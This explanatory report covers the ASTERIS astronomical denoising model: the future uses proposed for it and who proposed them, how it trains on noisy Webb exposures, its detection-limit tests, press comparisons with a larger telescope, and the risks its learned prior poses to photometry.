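# Planned uses of the ASTERIS imaging model across telescopes

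## What is ASTERIS, and what uses have been proposed for it?

ASTERIS is a machine-learning model that combines several telescope images of the same patch of sky into one image with less noise, making fainter stars and galaxies visible. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing built it and tested it on images from the James Webb Space Telescope and the 8.2-metre Subaru telescope in Hawaii. *Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, describes the model. According to the Xinhua news agency report *Chinese scientists develop AI model to push deep-space exploration*, researchers expect next-generation telescopes to use ASTERIS to study dark energy (the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion), dark matter (unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity), cosmic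 origins, and exoplanets (planets around other stars).

ASTERIS is software that astronomers run after the standard processing of raw images and before a program lists the objects in them. It needs no change to the telescope and also works on archived images.

### Exposures, noise and depth

An exposure is one image from a telescope camera. Deep surveys take many exposures of the same field because a single one rarely shows the faintest objects. GLIMPSE, a Webb programme whose data the Tsinghua team used, took 168 exposures of one field in a single filter, each about 14 minutes long, for a total of about 39 hours.

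Every exposure contains noise, meaning variation in the pixel values unrelated to the object of interest. Some of it comes from the detector and its electronics, but more comes from the sky. The sky is never fully dark because dust in the solar system scatters sunlight, the Milky Way adds a diffuse glow, and, for telescopes on the ground, the atmosphere scatters light as well. Software can subtract the average brightness of this background, but it can't subtract the random part in the same way because photons arrive irregularly. A pixel that should collect 10,000 photons will typically be off by about 100, the square root of that number.

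The signal-to-noise ratio is an object's light divided by that fluctuation. Against a background of 10,000 photons, an object that adds 500 has a ratio of about 5, while one that adds 100 has a ratio of about 1 and is indistinguishable from chance. The detection limit is the faintest brightness at which a search reliably finds objects. Astronomers often set it at a ratio of 5, written 5σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

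The usual way to raise the signal-to-noise ratio is co-addition, or stacking, in which astronomers align the exposures and average them pixel by pixel, discarding extreme values such as cosmic-ray hits. Averaging M exposures improves the ratio by a factor of √M, so 16 exposures give a fourfold gain and 256 give a sixteenfold gain. This rule holds only if the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in neighbouring pixels and in the other exposures. Guo and colleagues point out that real images don't meet this condition, because the telescope's blur, background structure and instrument quirks make neighbouring pixels correlated. Part of the noise therefore has a pattern, which a neural network can in principle learn and correct for.

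Astronomers give brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which a higher number means a fainter object. One magnitude is a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, in light. Under the square-root rule, reaching one magnitude fainter at the same signal-to-noise ratio takes the square of that factor, or about 6.3 times the exposure time. For Webb, moving the 5σ limit from magnitude 31 to 32 in a filter centred at 1.15 micrometres would take the total exposure from 4 days to roughly a month. Astronomers would therefore want software that can reach fainter objects without the added exposure time.

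A fainter detection limit is of little use if the extra objects are false, so observers measure both the completeness and the purity of a search. Completeness is the fraction of real sources that the search finds, and purity is the fraction of its detections that are real. If a field holds 100 real sources and the software lists 80 objects, of which 72 are real, completeness is 72% and purity is 90%. Loosening the detection threshold raises completeness but lowers purity, because the search picks up more bumps in the noise along with more faint galaxies.

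Measuring an object also requires a more accurate image than finding it does. A telescope blurs a point of light into a small characteristic shape, called the point spread function (PSF). Photometry measures a source's brightness in each filter, usually by adding up the pixels inside a small circle and correcting for the light that falls outside. In the Webb images that the team tested, a circle with a radius of 0.14 arcseconds encloses about 80% of a point source's light. A noise-removal method that widened the PSF or shifted the brightness could still help with listing faint objects, but it would be a serious problem for measuring the shapes of galaxies or the slight dimming of a star as a planet crosses it.

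The last term is redshift, written z. The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to the telescope, so its wavelength on arrival is 1 + z times the original. Ultraviolet light that leaves a galaxy at z = 9 with a wavelength of 0.12 micrometres reaches Webb at 1.2 micrometres, in the infrared. A galaxy with a higher redshift is more distant, and we see it at an earlier time in the universe's history. Astronomers measure redshift most reliably with a spectrum, which spreads the light out by wavelength. For very faint galaxies, they often have only the brightness in a set of filters, and they estimate the redshift by comparing those brightnesses. They call the object a candidate until a spectrum confirms the estimate.

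Guo and colleagues inserted artificial sources into real Webb images and found that ASTERIS's detection limit was about 1.0 magnitude fainter than co-addition's at 90% completeness, and more than 1.5 magnitudes fainter at 90% purity. In the JADES Origins Field, a very deep Webb field, they then identified 162 candidate galaxies at redshifts of about 9 and above, roughly three times as many as earlier searches had found.

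Press reports compared the one-magnitude gain to using a larger mirror. CGTN, the international arm of China's state television, likened it to widening the telescope's aperture from about 6 metres to nearly 10. Hua (2026), in *清华发布重要成果!突破天文观测深度极限*, a short report for *Science and Technology Daily*, gave the starting aperture as 6.4 metres and added that photon collection becomes nearly ten times as efficient. A 10-metre mirror gathers about 2.4 times the light of a 6.4-metre one, close to the factor of 2.5 in one magnitude. The "nearly ten times" figure is closer to the 6.3-fold saving in exposure time, but overstates it. A real 10-metre telescope would also produce sharper images, whereas ASTERIS aims to leave sharpness unchanged, so the comparison holds only for depth.

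### The team, the paper and the name

ASTERIS is joint work between Tsinghua's Department of Automation and Department of Astronomy. Dai Qionghai, a professor in Automation, leads a group in computational imaging, which involves designing optics and algorithms together. The group also works outside astronomy. *北京信息科学与技术国家研究中心简报* (2026), the newsletter of BNRist, a Tsinghua research centre that Dai directs, announced ASTERIS in the same issue as the group's method for printing three-dimensional objects with holographic light. Wu Jiamin is an associate professor in the same department as Dai. Cai Zheng, an associate professor in Astronomy, studies distant galaxies and the gas between them, which is also the subject of the paper's one worked application.

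Dai, Cai and Wu are the corresponding authors. The first three of the paper's thirteen authors contributed equally. They are Guo Yuduo and Zhang Hao, postdoctoral researchers in automation, and Li Mingyu, a doctoral student in astronomy. According to the paper, the method was developed mainly by automation researchers, and the telescope data were prepared mainly by astronomers, including a co-author at Japanese institutes who helped with the Subaru images. The team has released its code, along with trained versions of the model for one camera on each telescope.

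According to the journal version (Guo 2026), the team submitted the paper on 12 May 2025, and *Science* accepted it on 28 January 2026 and released it online on 19 February. Chinese accounts give the release date as 20 February, which was the date in Beijing at the time.

The model is called 星衍 (Xingyan) in Chinese, and its English name, ASTERIS, has two official meanings. In *Science*, Guo and co-authors expand it as "Astronomical Self-supervised Transformer-based Denoising". "Self-supervised" means that the model trains on noisy images alone, without clean ones to copy, and a transformer is a type of neural network. The announcement from Tsinghua University's astronomy department, *AI-Powered "ASTERIS" Model Pushes the Frontiers of Deep-Universe Exploration* (2026), instead gives "Astronomical Spatiotemporal Enhancement and Reconstruction for Image Synthesis", which Xinhua also uses. This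 second version fits the letters better but describes the method less accurately, because "image synthesis" in machine learning usually means generating new pictures, whereas ASTERIS estimates what the camera would have recorded with less noise.

### Who proposed which use

The *Science* paper presents the search for early galaxies as an example application. It uses faint spiral arms, crowded fields and a gravitationally lensed arc (the stretched image of a distant galaxy behind a massive object) to check that the model recovers real structure. It also explains how to adapt the model to surveys with more or fewer exposures. Its main text does not propose using the model to study dark matter, dark energy or exoplanets, or name any future telescope on which the team plans to run it.

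The broader claims come from announcements and news reports. The astronomy department says ASTERIS has "cross-platform compatibility", based on the Subaru test, for which the team had to train a separate model. It also describes ASTERIS as "poised to become a universal platform for next-generation missions" and gives one example of such a mission, the MUltiplexed Survey Telescope (MUST). Its text does not mention dark matter, dark energy or exoplanets.

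Those three subjects appear in the last sentence of Xinhua's report, which attributes the expectation to unnamed "researchers". The sentence follows a remark by Dai about the faithful reconstruction of faint objects. CGTN, which credits Xinhua for part of its material, puts that remark and the list of future uses in the same paragraph. The list has no quotation marks, and CGTN writes "is expected" without saying who expects it, though a quick reader would attribute the list to Dai. He may well have said it in an interview or a press briefing, but neither report makes this clear.

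A week after publication, a website of the automation department posted Tsinghua University's *Science 2026* (2026), which reproduces Xinhua's text almost word for word, including the sentence on future uses. The posting suggests that the department was content with the list, but it adds no detail. The four subjects therefore appear in three places, but these amount to a single statement because they share the same wording or the same source.

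Other Chinese coverage from the same days omits the list. Deng (2026), in *最暗弱深空星系图绘制成功*, a longer report for *Guangming Daily* with several quotations from team members, makes only the general claim that the model transfers easily between observing platforms and wavebands and can serve as an all-purpose tool for improving deep-space data. Neither Hua nor the BNRist newsletter mentions future uses.

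The press reports are loosely worded. Removing noise cannot give a camera new wavelengths, yet Xinhua says the technique extends Webb's coverage from visible light at about 500 nanometres to the mid-infrared at 5 micrometres. Deng more sensibly describes this range as the wavelengths over which the team has applied the model, although the Webb filters in the paper start at about 700 nanometres. Since the reporting on completed work is this imprecise, the sentence about future work is a poor basis for fine distinctions, such as whether "exoplanets" means taking pictures of planets or measuring the light of their stars.

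MUST is the most concrete item in any of these statements. It appears because Cai leads the project; Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua's Zheng Cai Wins 2024 "Science Exploration Award* (2024) names him as its principal investigator. The telescope's home page, Tsinghua University's *Making the World a Better Place to be Seeking*, lists the nature of dark matter and dark energy among its aims and gives 2029 for first light, the first observations with a new telescope. Two of the items on Xinhua's list may have come from that page, but this is a guess, and it doesn't explain the exoplanets, which the page does not mention. The page does not mention ASTERIS either. MUST will mainly record spectra, while ASTERIS works on stacks of images, and the announcement does not explain how the two would be used together.

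A separate feature, Tsinghua University's *Unveiling the Dark Universe*, does not mention ASTERIS, though it is easy to mistake for that explanation. It describes artificial intelligence for MUST, gives 2030 as the telescope's completion date, and promises results on both dark matter and dark energy. The models it describes are trained on simulated universes to pick out the effects of gravitational lensing and cosmic expansion, while ASTERIS was trained on real exposures for the narrower task of removing noise.

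As of early December 2026, the team has not publicly named a project, an instrument or a date for using ASTERIS to study dark matter, dark energy or exoplanets. It has also not said which images the model would process for each subject, or what astronomers would then measure in them.

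## How does ASTERIS find fainter objects in the same exposures?

Co-addition treats every pixel separately, while ASTERIS estimates the light at each point from a whole block of neighbouring pixels across eight exposures. This lets it find fainter objects by using regularities in the block, both in the noise and in how real stars and galaxies look.

### What averaging leaves behind

The square-root rule assumes independent noise, but work on Hubble Space Telescope images shows that real data can depart substantially from it. Before astronomers stack exposures, they resample them onto a common pixel grid. *Drizzle*, a paper on a widely used resampling method, notes that the method often divides the signal of one detector pixel among several output pixels. Neighbouring pixels then share part of their noise.

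*Bright z~9 Galaxies in Parallel* (2022), a search for early galaxies in Hubble images, gives the two extremes for the noise in a sum of N pixels, where the noise in each pixel has standard deviation σ. The total noise is σ√N if the pixels are independent and σN if they all rise and fall together. The Tsinghua team does photometry in a circle with a radius of 0.14 arcseconds, which covers about 38 of the team's 0.04-arcsecond pixels, so the noise inside would be about 6σ in the first case and 38σ in the second. Real images fall between the two. *CANDELS Multi-wavelength Catalogs* (2013), a catalogue from a large Hubble survey, warns that error estimates that ignore correlation between pixels can be too small by a factor of up to 2 or 3.

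Correlation between exposures is more harmful because it limits how much extra observing time can reduce the noise. If the noise in any two exposures has a correlation ρ, averaging M of them leaves a variance of σ²[1 + (M − 1)ρ]/M, which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of only 1%, averaging 168 exposures leaves noise of about 0.13σ, compared with 0.08σ under the square-root rule. Observers reduce this correlation by dithering, or pointing the telescope in a slightly different direction for each exposure, so that a detector flaw doesn't always land on the same piece of sky.

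Correlated noise is also partly predictable. If an electronic disturbance brightens a whole row of pixels, software can use the rest of the row to estimate how much to subtract from any one of them. Photon noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so software can only reduce it by using known properties of real objects. Webb spreads a star's light over several pixels in a known shape, and the star appears at the same position in every exposure. A chance peak usually has the wrong shape or appears in only one exposure.

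### Training without clean images

ASTERIS extends Noise2Noise, which trains a noise-removal network on pairs of noisy images instead of pairing noisy images with clean versions of the same scenes. Astronomers have no clean images of the faint sky. They can simulate some, but simulations differ from real data, or they can pair short exposures with long ones, which uses up telescope time.

*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with a set of unreliable readings of a room's temperature. The number with the smallest average squared distance from the readings is their mean, and the number with the smallest average absolute distance is their median. Training a network amounts to solving this problem for every possible input. If the training penalises squared error, the network's best output for each input is the average of all the targets that could go with it.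 The targets can therefore be noisy, as long as their noise averages to zero.

The algebra is short. Let x be the true scene, and let y₁ = x + e₁ and y₂ = x + e₂ be two exposures of it with independent noise. The network f receives y₁ and has to predict y₂. Its expected squared error is

E|f(y₁) − y₂|² = E|f(y₁) − x|² + E|e₂|²

The cross-term vanishes because e₂ averages to zero and is unrelated to y₁. The last term is the noise in the target, which the network can't change. Any improvement in predicting the second noisy exposure therefore improves the prediction of the true scene by the same amount, even though nobody has a noise-free image of it.

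In tests on photographs with artificial noise, Lehtinen and colleagues found that a network trained on noisy targets scored 31.61 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, almost the same as the 31.63 decibels scored by one trained on clean targets. When the team blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels were correlated, training took longer, but the final quality stayed within 0.1 decibels.

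They also compared two ways of using 2,000 image captures. The first was to photograph 100 scenes 20 times each and use 19 captures of each scene to make a clean target. The second was to photograph 1,000 scenes twice each. The second gave results several tenths of a decibel better because the network saw more scenes.

*Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) notes that pairs of noisy images of the same scene, aligned to the pixel, are often impractical or costly to obtain in biomedical work. Deep sky surveys routinely produce such pairs because observers already take many exposures of each field.

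Earlier astronomical versions of Noise2Noise mostly worked on one image at a time, such as a finished co-addition. Because a co-addition averages the exposures, a bump that appeared in all eight looks the same as a stronger one that appeared in only a few. Guo and colleagues designed ASTERIS to use the individual exposures, which preserve this difference.

### From a stack of exposures to one image

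The process starts with ordinary data reduction. For Webb, the team ran the observatory's standard software and removed striping caused by the detector electronics. For the JADES Origins Field, they also inspected the images by eye and dropped 27 exposures with scattered light or wave-like patterns. They then aligned the exposures by matching their objects to published catalogues, resampled them to 0.04-arcsecond pixels, and stacked them into a cube with two dimensions for the sky and one for the exposure number.

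Next, the software separates bright pixels from faint ones. It calculates the standard deviation σ of the pixel values across the stack and sets aside every value above 3σ. It takes the median of these bright values, which removes leftover cosmic-ray hits, and keeps the result for the end. Only the part below 3σ goes through the network.

A very faint object survives this cut because the cut applies to each exposure separately. A pixel that is 5σ above the noise after co-adding eight exposures is only about 1.8σ above it in each one. The cut removes parts of brighter objects, and in the team's tests it removed some pixels from sources at magnitude 30 or brighter.

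The 3σ cut handles the huge range of brightness in astronomical images. Without it, errors on a few bright stars would dominate the training, which would then do little to improve the network's accuracy on the faint background. When Guo and colleagues trained a version with no cut, completeness and purity both became much worse. Giving bright pixels less weight in the training helped, but not as much as the 3σ cut. A 2σ cut left more outliers in the images because more pixels bypassed the network, and a 5σ cut slightly lowered purity.

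The press accounts mention a "photometric adaptive screening mechanism", which may refer to this step, but the *Science* paper doesn't describe a component by that name.

The software then rescales each pixel value X in the faint part to Z = (X − μ)/σ, where μ is the median and σ is the standard deviation. This puts images from different filters and observing programmes on a common scale.

Training needs at least 16 exposures of the same field. The software randomly picks eight as the input and another eight as the target, and draws new sets before every pass through the data. The training set for NIRCam, Webb's near-infrared camera, consisted of 60,000 pairs of cubes, each with eight exposures of 128 × 128 pixels. The exposures came from GLIMPSE, a survey of the Hubble Ultra Deep Field, and two programmes covering the JADES Origins Field. The team trained separate models for the camera's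 short- and long-wavelength detectors, which behave differently. Training each model took about 26 hours on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors.

After training, the network doesn't need a target set. It can process any eight exposures from the same instrument and takes about 18 seconds for a field of 1,650 × 1,650 pixels. The software then reverses the rescaling and puts the bright part back to produce the final image.

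### The loss function

A loss function is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. The network produces a cleaned version of each of the eight input exposures, and ASTERIS scores these outputs against the eight target exposures in two ways:

L_avg = sum over pixels of (mean of the 8 outputs − mean of the 8 targets)²

L_frame = average over the 8 pairs of (sum over pixels of |output − target|)

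L = L_avg + 0.125 × L_frame

The first term is the Noise2Noise rule applied to the averaged stack. Its squared error pushes the averaged output towards the expected brightness of the sky at each point. Guo and colleagues credit this term with raising completeness, since lower noise in the averaged image makes faint sources stand out.

The second term compares the exposures one by one and uses absolute error, which favours the median and so resists outliers. Suppose a pixel reads 10, 11, 9, 10, 12, 8 and 10 in seven exposures, and 90 in the eighth because of a cosmic ray that earlier processing missed. The mean is 20, but the median is still 10. A network trained only on squared error could learn to reproduce such spikes as faint light, and a search program could then mistake them for sources. According to the team, the second term raises purity by suppressing these false peaks.

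The team chose the factor of 0.125 empirically, and the method isn't very sensitive to it. Models trained with a factor ten times smaller or ten times larger performed similarly overall, and all three did better than models trained with only one of the two terms.

Tsinghua University's announcement calls this combination "inter-frame median, intra-frame average", which sounds like a median between exposures and an average within each one. The Chinese phrase Deng quotes, roughly "median for each moment, mean over the whole time", is closer to the equations.

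### The network

The network is a three-dimensional U-Net. A U-Net shrinks an image in stages, so that each remaining cell summarises a larger area, and then enlarges it again to full size. Direct links between the two halves preserve fine detail that shrinking would otherwise lose. ASTERIS applies these steps to the whole cube. Its basic operation, a convolution, combines each value with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 × 3 block that spans adjacent pixels and adjacent exposures.

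Each convolution processes only a small neighbourhood, but background patterns can stretch across much of an image. The team therefore added attention, the central operation in transformer networks, which lets distant parts of the input affect one another. Ordinary attention compares every position with every other, which would take about 17 billion comparisons for one training cube of about 131,000 positions.

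ASTERIS instead adapts Restormer, a design originally made for restoring photographs. *Efficient Transformer for High Resolution Image Motion Deblurring* (2025) explains that Restormer saves computation by comparing channels instead of positions. A channel is a map of where one learned pattern, such as an edge or a smooth slope, occurs in the image. With 48 channels, for example, the table of comparisons would have 48 × 48 entries, whatever the size of the image, and the total computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

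The order of the exposures hardly affects what ASTERIS detects. Guo and colleagues shuffled the same eight exposures five times and got nearly identical detections. They call the method "spatiotemporal" because its third dimension consists of repeated exposures of one scene, but the network doesn't use that dimension to follow changes over time.

### The test with artificial sources

To measure the gain, the team added artificial sources to real images so that it knew the position of every source. It started with the 168 GLIMPSE exposures in the 1.15-micrometre filter and chose a 128 × 128 pixel region with no visible objects. It drew eight exposures at random, added 25 point sources with Webb's PSF, and repeated this 2,000 times. This produced 50,000 sources between magnitudes 27.5 and 31.5 on real noise, with more faint sources than bright ones, as in the real sky.

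The team processed each set with ASTERIS, co-addition and several other methods, then ran the same source-finding program, Source Extractor, on every result. A detection counted as real if it lay within one pixel of an artificial source. Besides completeness and purity, the team calculated the F-score, which combines them:

F = 2 × completeness × purity / (completeness + purity)

A search with 72% completeness and 90% purity has an F-score of 0.80. The score is high only when both fractions are.

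The table gives the gain in detection limit, in magnitudes, over plain co-addition. The Noise2Noise values for purity and F-score were calculated by subtracting the difference between the two methods from the ASTERIS gain.

| Where the limit is set | Noise2Noise | ASTERIS |
|---|---|---|
| 90% completeness | 0.1 | about 1.0 |
| 90% purity | about 0.5 | more than 1.5 |
| F-score of 0.9 | about 0.3 | about 1.7 |

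The Noise2Noise model in this comparison used a network similar to ASTERIS's but worked on the finished co-addition. The difference between the columns is therefore good evidence that the gain comes from access to the separate exposures, not only from a powerful network. The team also checked that ASTERIS preserved the PSF and the brightness of the sources.

The main version of the test covered only one patch of sky, about 5 arcseconds wide, in one filter. Guo and colleagues call the 2,000 backgrounds statistically independent, but all of the backgrounds were drawn from the same 168 exposures, so each exposure appeared about 95 times. The 50,000 sources allow a very precise measurement of performance on this patch, but provide less information about how performance varies elsewhere. A second test, in a larger field with the bright sources masked, gave similar improvements.

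The training and test data are also more alike than the journal version, Guo (2026), suggests. It describes the training data as coming from "four other observing programs", but the preprint's supplement lists GLIMPSE itself among the data sets, with different NIRCam detectors assigned to training and testing. The network was not trained on the test images, but it was trained on others from the same programme, taken with the same camera and filter.

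The purity figure also depends on the search settings. The team set Source Extractor to accept any group of eight connected pixels above 0.5σ, a low threshold meant to catch as many sources as possible. An astronomer working with co-added images would normally use a stricter threshold, and would get fewer false detections but miss some real sources. Using the same settings for every method makes the comparison easy to follow, but it doesn't show how much of the 1.5-magnitude gain would remain if each method had its own best threshold. For the search in the JADES Origins Field, the team raised the threshold to 1.3σ.

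### The test against 168 exposures

Artificial point sources are simpler than a real field, so the team also tested ASTERIS on real objects near a bright source in the GLIMPSE images. They co-added all 168 exposures to make a deep reference image, in which Source Extractor found 168 sources (the matching number is a coincidence). With only eight exposures, co-addition recovered 50 of those sources and ASTERIS recovered 93. The journal version lists 169 sources, of which co-addition recovered 50 and ASTERIS recovered 97.

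ASTERIS found 55% of the reference sources with about 5% of the observing time, while co-addition found 30% with the same time. This is roughly consistent with the first test. By the square-root rule, 168 exposures should go about 1.65 magnitudes deeper than eight. A gain of one magnitude makes up much of that difference, and the sources that ASTERIS missed are presumably among the faintest.

The published comparison shows how many known sources each method recovered, but the text doesn't include the number of ASTERIS detections that had no counterpart in the reference image. The comparison therefore supports the claim about completeness better than the one about purity. It also covers only one field.

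The team also compared the shapes of faint structures with those in the 168-exposure image, using a structural similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. The score for a spiral galaxy's arms rose from 0.37 with co-addition to 0.67 with ASTERIS, and the score for a gravitationally lensed arc rose from 0.59 to 0.81.

Finally, the team ran ASTERIS on all 168 exposures, co-added in groups of 21 to make the eight inputs the network needs. The number of sources in the crowded field rose to 229, about 35% more than in the reference image. There was no deeper image of the field to check the additional 60 or so sources against. The evidence for them is therefore indirect, and depends on ASTERIS being as reliable at this depth as it was with eight exposures.

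### What the exposures must have in common

The network accepts only an even number of exposures. The team chose eight because deep Webb surveys typically use nine pointings and larger stacks need more memory. They also built a four-exposure version for wide surveys, which spend less time on each field. That version improved the detection limit at 90% completeness by 0.7 magnitudes, compared with 1.0 for the eight-exposure version. The smaller gain is consistent with ASTERIS getting much of its advantage from comparing exposures, since four exposures allow fewer comparisons.

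Surveys with more than eight exposures can first co-add them in eight groups. With 24 exposures, for instance, each input would be the average of three. The groups don't have to be exactly equal, and the team also tried the method with 21 exposures.

The eight exposures given to ASTERIS must all be different. When Guo and colleagues gave the network eight copies of a single exposure, it produced numerous false sources. They then tried four copies each of two exposures, and two copies each of four exposures. Even the last set produced many false detections, while eight separate exposures of the same field gave a clean result. In the training data, a bump that appeared in all eight exposures was nearly always a real object, because independent noise rarely repeats. Copying an exposure repeats its noise exactly, so the network treats the repeated bumps as stars and galaxies.

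The network would also learn to keep any unwanted light that stays at one position on the sky throughout the observations. If a patch of scattered light appears in both the input and target exposures, predicting it lowers the loss. This is one reason for processing the exposures carefully beforehand.

The Noise2Noise argument also assumes that the true scene, x, is the same in both exposures. If a star brightens during the observations, or an asteroid drifts across the field, there is no single true scene for the network to predict. ASTERIS assigns exposures to the input and target sets at random, so the network has no information about when the target exposures were taken and can at best predict something like the typical state of the sky. An object that appears in only one exposure looks much like a cosmic-ray hit, which the method is designed to suppress. The final product is also one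 image per stack, so it couldn't show a change between exposures anyway.

### What one magnitude is worth

By the square-root rule, matching a one-magnitude gain takes about 6.3 times the exposure time. The eight GLIMPSE exposures took just under two hours, so matching the gain would take about 50 exposures totaling nearly 12 hours.

CGTN's comparison with a mirror of nearly 10 metres is based only on the 2.5-fold increase in light from the object. A 10-metre mirror would also collect 2.5 times as much background light, which would raise the noise by a factor of 1.58. If its images were no sharper than Webb's, the signal-to-noise ratio would improve by a factor of only 2.5/1.58 ≈ 1.58, or half a magnitude. To gain a full magnitude from size alone, a mirror would have to be 2.5 times as wide as Webb's, or about 16 metres across.

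The 10-metre figure is right only because a larger space telescope also produces sharper images. Its PSF narrows as the diameter grows, so a star's light falls on an area of sky 2.5 times smaller. That cancels the additional background, and the telescope gains the full magnitude. The comparison therefore works for stars and very compact galaxies, which resemble the artificial sources in the team's test. For a large, diffuse galaxy, a sharper PSF would not reduce the background, so the 10-metre telescope would gain only about half a magnitude.

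The claim that photon collection becomes nearly ten times as efficient probably comes from the team, since Deng attributes it to a member. In Deng's report, it follows two figures, a gain of 1.0 magnitude in completeness and 1.6 in accuracy, which presumably means purity. These gains are equivalent to exposures about 6 and 19 times as long, and a factor of ten would correspond to 1.25 magnitudes, so "nearly ten" may be a loose summary of the two. ASTERIS does not increase the number of photons collected. A larger mirror would collect more light from every object in view, while the gain from ASTERIS depends on how closely new images resemble its training images.

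## What did a Science reviewer say, and can measurements on the cleaned images be trusted?

According to Xinhua, one reviewer of the *Science* paper called it "a very relevant piece of work" that "can have an important impact across astronomy". Deng quotes two remarks in Chinese. The first is "outstanding work and a powerful tool". The second is probably a translation of the remark in Xinhua, but with the stronger "will" in place of "can". Deng attributes both to 审稿人, which can mean one reviewer or several.

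Neither report names a reviewer or explains how the journalists obtained the remarks. Reviews go to a journal's editors and the paper's authors, so the remarks most likely reached the press through the team, which had an incentive to pick favourable sentences. Xinhua's quotation begins with "Overall", which suggests that it summed up a longer review, and such reviews usually contain specific criticisms. *Science* released methods, figures, tables and a data file with the paper, but no reviews. *Nature* automatically publishes the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies for research articles submitted since 16 June 2025.

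The praise carries some weight, since it presumably comes from a specialist who read the full manuscript. But reviewers don't normally rerun the software, and "can have an important impact" is a forecast. The remark contains no judgement on dark matter, dark energy or exoplanets, and no estimate of how accurate the cleaned images are.

There is little comment from outside the review process. The summary of Sky & Telescope's *AI Reveals New Galaxies in James Webb Space Telescope Images* (2026) repeats the team's figure of one magnitude. Xinhua and Deng quote only team members and the anonymous reviewers.

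Vaheb, Fabbro and Draper (2026) are more critical in *AstroSURE*, a comparison of noise-removal methods for telescope images. They object that ASTERIS needs several exposures, which astronomers often don't have, and that its large network drastically increases the computation needed. The first objection matters for single images but hardly for deep surveys. Their own tests give some support to the second, since Restormer, the design that ASTERIS adapts, took 83 hours to train, compared with about four for a small U-Net. Once trained, though, ASTERIS takes only seconds per field. They did not run ASTERIS, so their comment concerns its practicality, not its accuracy.

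### How a learned prior can change a source

A prior is what a method assumes about a scene before it uses the data. ASTERIS learns its prior from its training images, and that prior includes how common faint sources are and what they look like. The prior affects the result most when the data are ambiguous, which is also when astronomers most want help.

A simplified sky shows the effect. Suppose that 1% of positions contain a source of brightness 3, in units of the noise σ, and the rest are empty. If the measured value at a position is y, the odds that it contains a source are

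odds = (0.01 / 0.99) × exp(3y − 4.5)

The first factor is the prior, and the exponential is how many times more likely the value y is with a source than without one. With squared error, the ideal output is the mean of the possible brightnesses, which here is 3 times the probability of a source. With absolute error, it is the median, which is 3 if that probability is above one half and 0 otherwise.

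| Measured value | Probability of a source | Output with squared error | Output with absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 48% | 1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 95% | 2.8 | 3 |

A real source measured at its true brightness of 3 loses more than half its light in one case and disappears in the other. An empty position where noise reaches 4 ends up looking like a real source, and it is convincing because the network has also smoothed the sky around it.

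In a field of 1,650 × 1,650 independent positions, noise would exceed 4 at about 85 empty positions, and about 4,300 real sources would also exceed 4, so about 98% of these bright positions would be real. If the same network processed a field with a tenth as many sources, there would still be about 85 false ones but only about 430 real ones. Only about 83% of the bright positions would then be real, and the drop would not be visible in the cleaned image.

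Minimizing squared error also dims faint sources on average. Over many repetitions of the noise, a source of brightness 3 would come out at about half its true brightness. The missing light would be spread over the empty positions, so the total brightness of the field would still be correct and checking it would not reveal the problem.

ASTERIS uses eight exposures and the shape of the PSF, which give it far more information than one value per position. This should shift the ambiguous range towards fainter sources, but some sources will always fall within it.

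### The team's checks on sharpness and brightness

Team members told Deng that earlier AI methods often relied on general measures of image quality, which can give a network a higher score for smoothing away faint signals or changing the shapes of objects. They said they judged ASTERIS on detection, shape and brightness instead.

To check sharpness, Guo and colleagues used PSFEx to extract the PSF from each method's output in the test with artificial sources. They averaged each PSF around its centre to get a profile of brightness against radius, then compared the profiles with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For ASTERIS and co-addition, the p-value was 0.9, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 90% of the time if there were no underlying difference. For Noise2Noise, it was below 0.05, which the team interpreted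 as a loss of sharpness.

The result for Noise2Noise shows that the test could detect some changes in the PSF. But a p-value of 0.9 means only that the test found no difference, and its ability to find one depends on the number of data points. A profile sampled every 0.04 arcseconds out to 0.4 arcseconds has about ten points. With ten points in each profile, the cumulative distributions would have to differ by at least 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The test also assumes that the measurements are independent, but neighbouring points on a profile are related. For precise work, an astronomer would need an upper limit on the change in the PSF's width, such as "less than 1%".

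The 3σ cut further complicates the check, because part of a brighter source bypasses the network and keeps its shape by design. PSF programs generally rely on brighter sources, which give a clearer profile, so the result may be less informative about the faintest sources, which depend most on the network.

The team measured brightness at the known position of each artificial source, a method called forced photometry. This includes sources that a search would miss, so it avoids the bias of measuring only those that noise has made brighter. The team found no systematic error, which is good evidence against the severe dimming in the simplified example. Precision for faint sources was slightly better than with co-addition.

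That improvement is small compared with the gain in detection. Going one magnitude deeper by observing 6.3 times as long would have cut the random error in a faint source's brightness by a factor of 2.5. This suggests that ASTERIS smooths the empty sky much more than it corrects the noise on top of a source. A smoother sky makes sources easier to find, but their measured brightness may be little more accurate than before.

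The difference affects the error bars. In the JADES Origins Field, the team estimated photometric errors by measuring how much the brightness varied among 10,000 circles placed at random on empty sky. This is standard practice for co-added images, where the noise on a faint source is about the same as beside it. In a cleaned image, the scatter of the empty sky could be smaller than the true error on the source. If the true error were twice that scatter, a source listed at 5σ would be at 2.5σ. Astronomers could avoid this by estimating the errors from artificial sources of similar brightness.

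The team ran two further consistency checks. It drew brightness profiles across the boundary between pixels the network processes and those that bypass it, and found no jump. It also repeated its test of exposure order on real images in the 0.9-micrometre filter, subtracting one result from another in an ordinary field and a crowded one. These checks rule out some software faults, but they would miss an error that the network made every time.

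### When cleaner images give worse measurements

Independent work on related methods shows why brightness should be tested separately. In *The PAU Survey*, Chen, Eriksen and colleagues (2026) studied galaxies observed through 40 narrow filters at wavelengths from 450 to 850 nanometres. Each filter admits little light, so the faintest galaxies typically have a signal-to-noise ratio below 3.

One study used Noise2Void, which trains on single noisy images by hiding a pixel and predicting it from its neighbours. On simulated images, it raised a standard quality score from 8 to 38 decibels. But on real images of galaxies between magnitudes 21.5 and 23, the ratio of brightness after cleaning to brightness before cleaning peaked at 0.36. Although the images looked better, many faint galaxies had lost almost two-thirds of their measured light.

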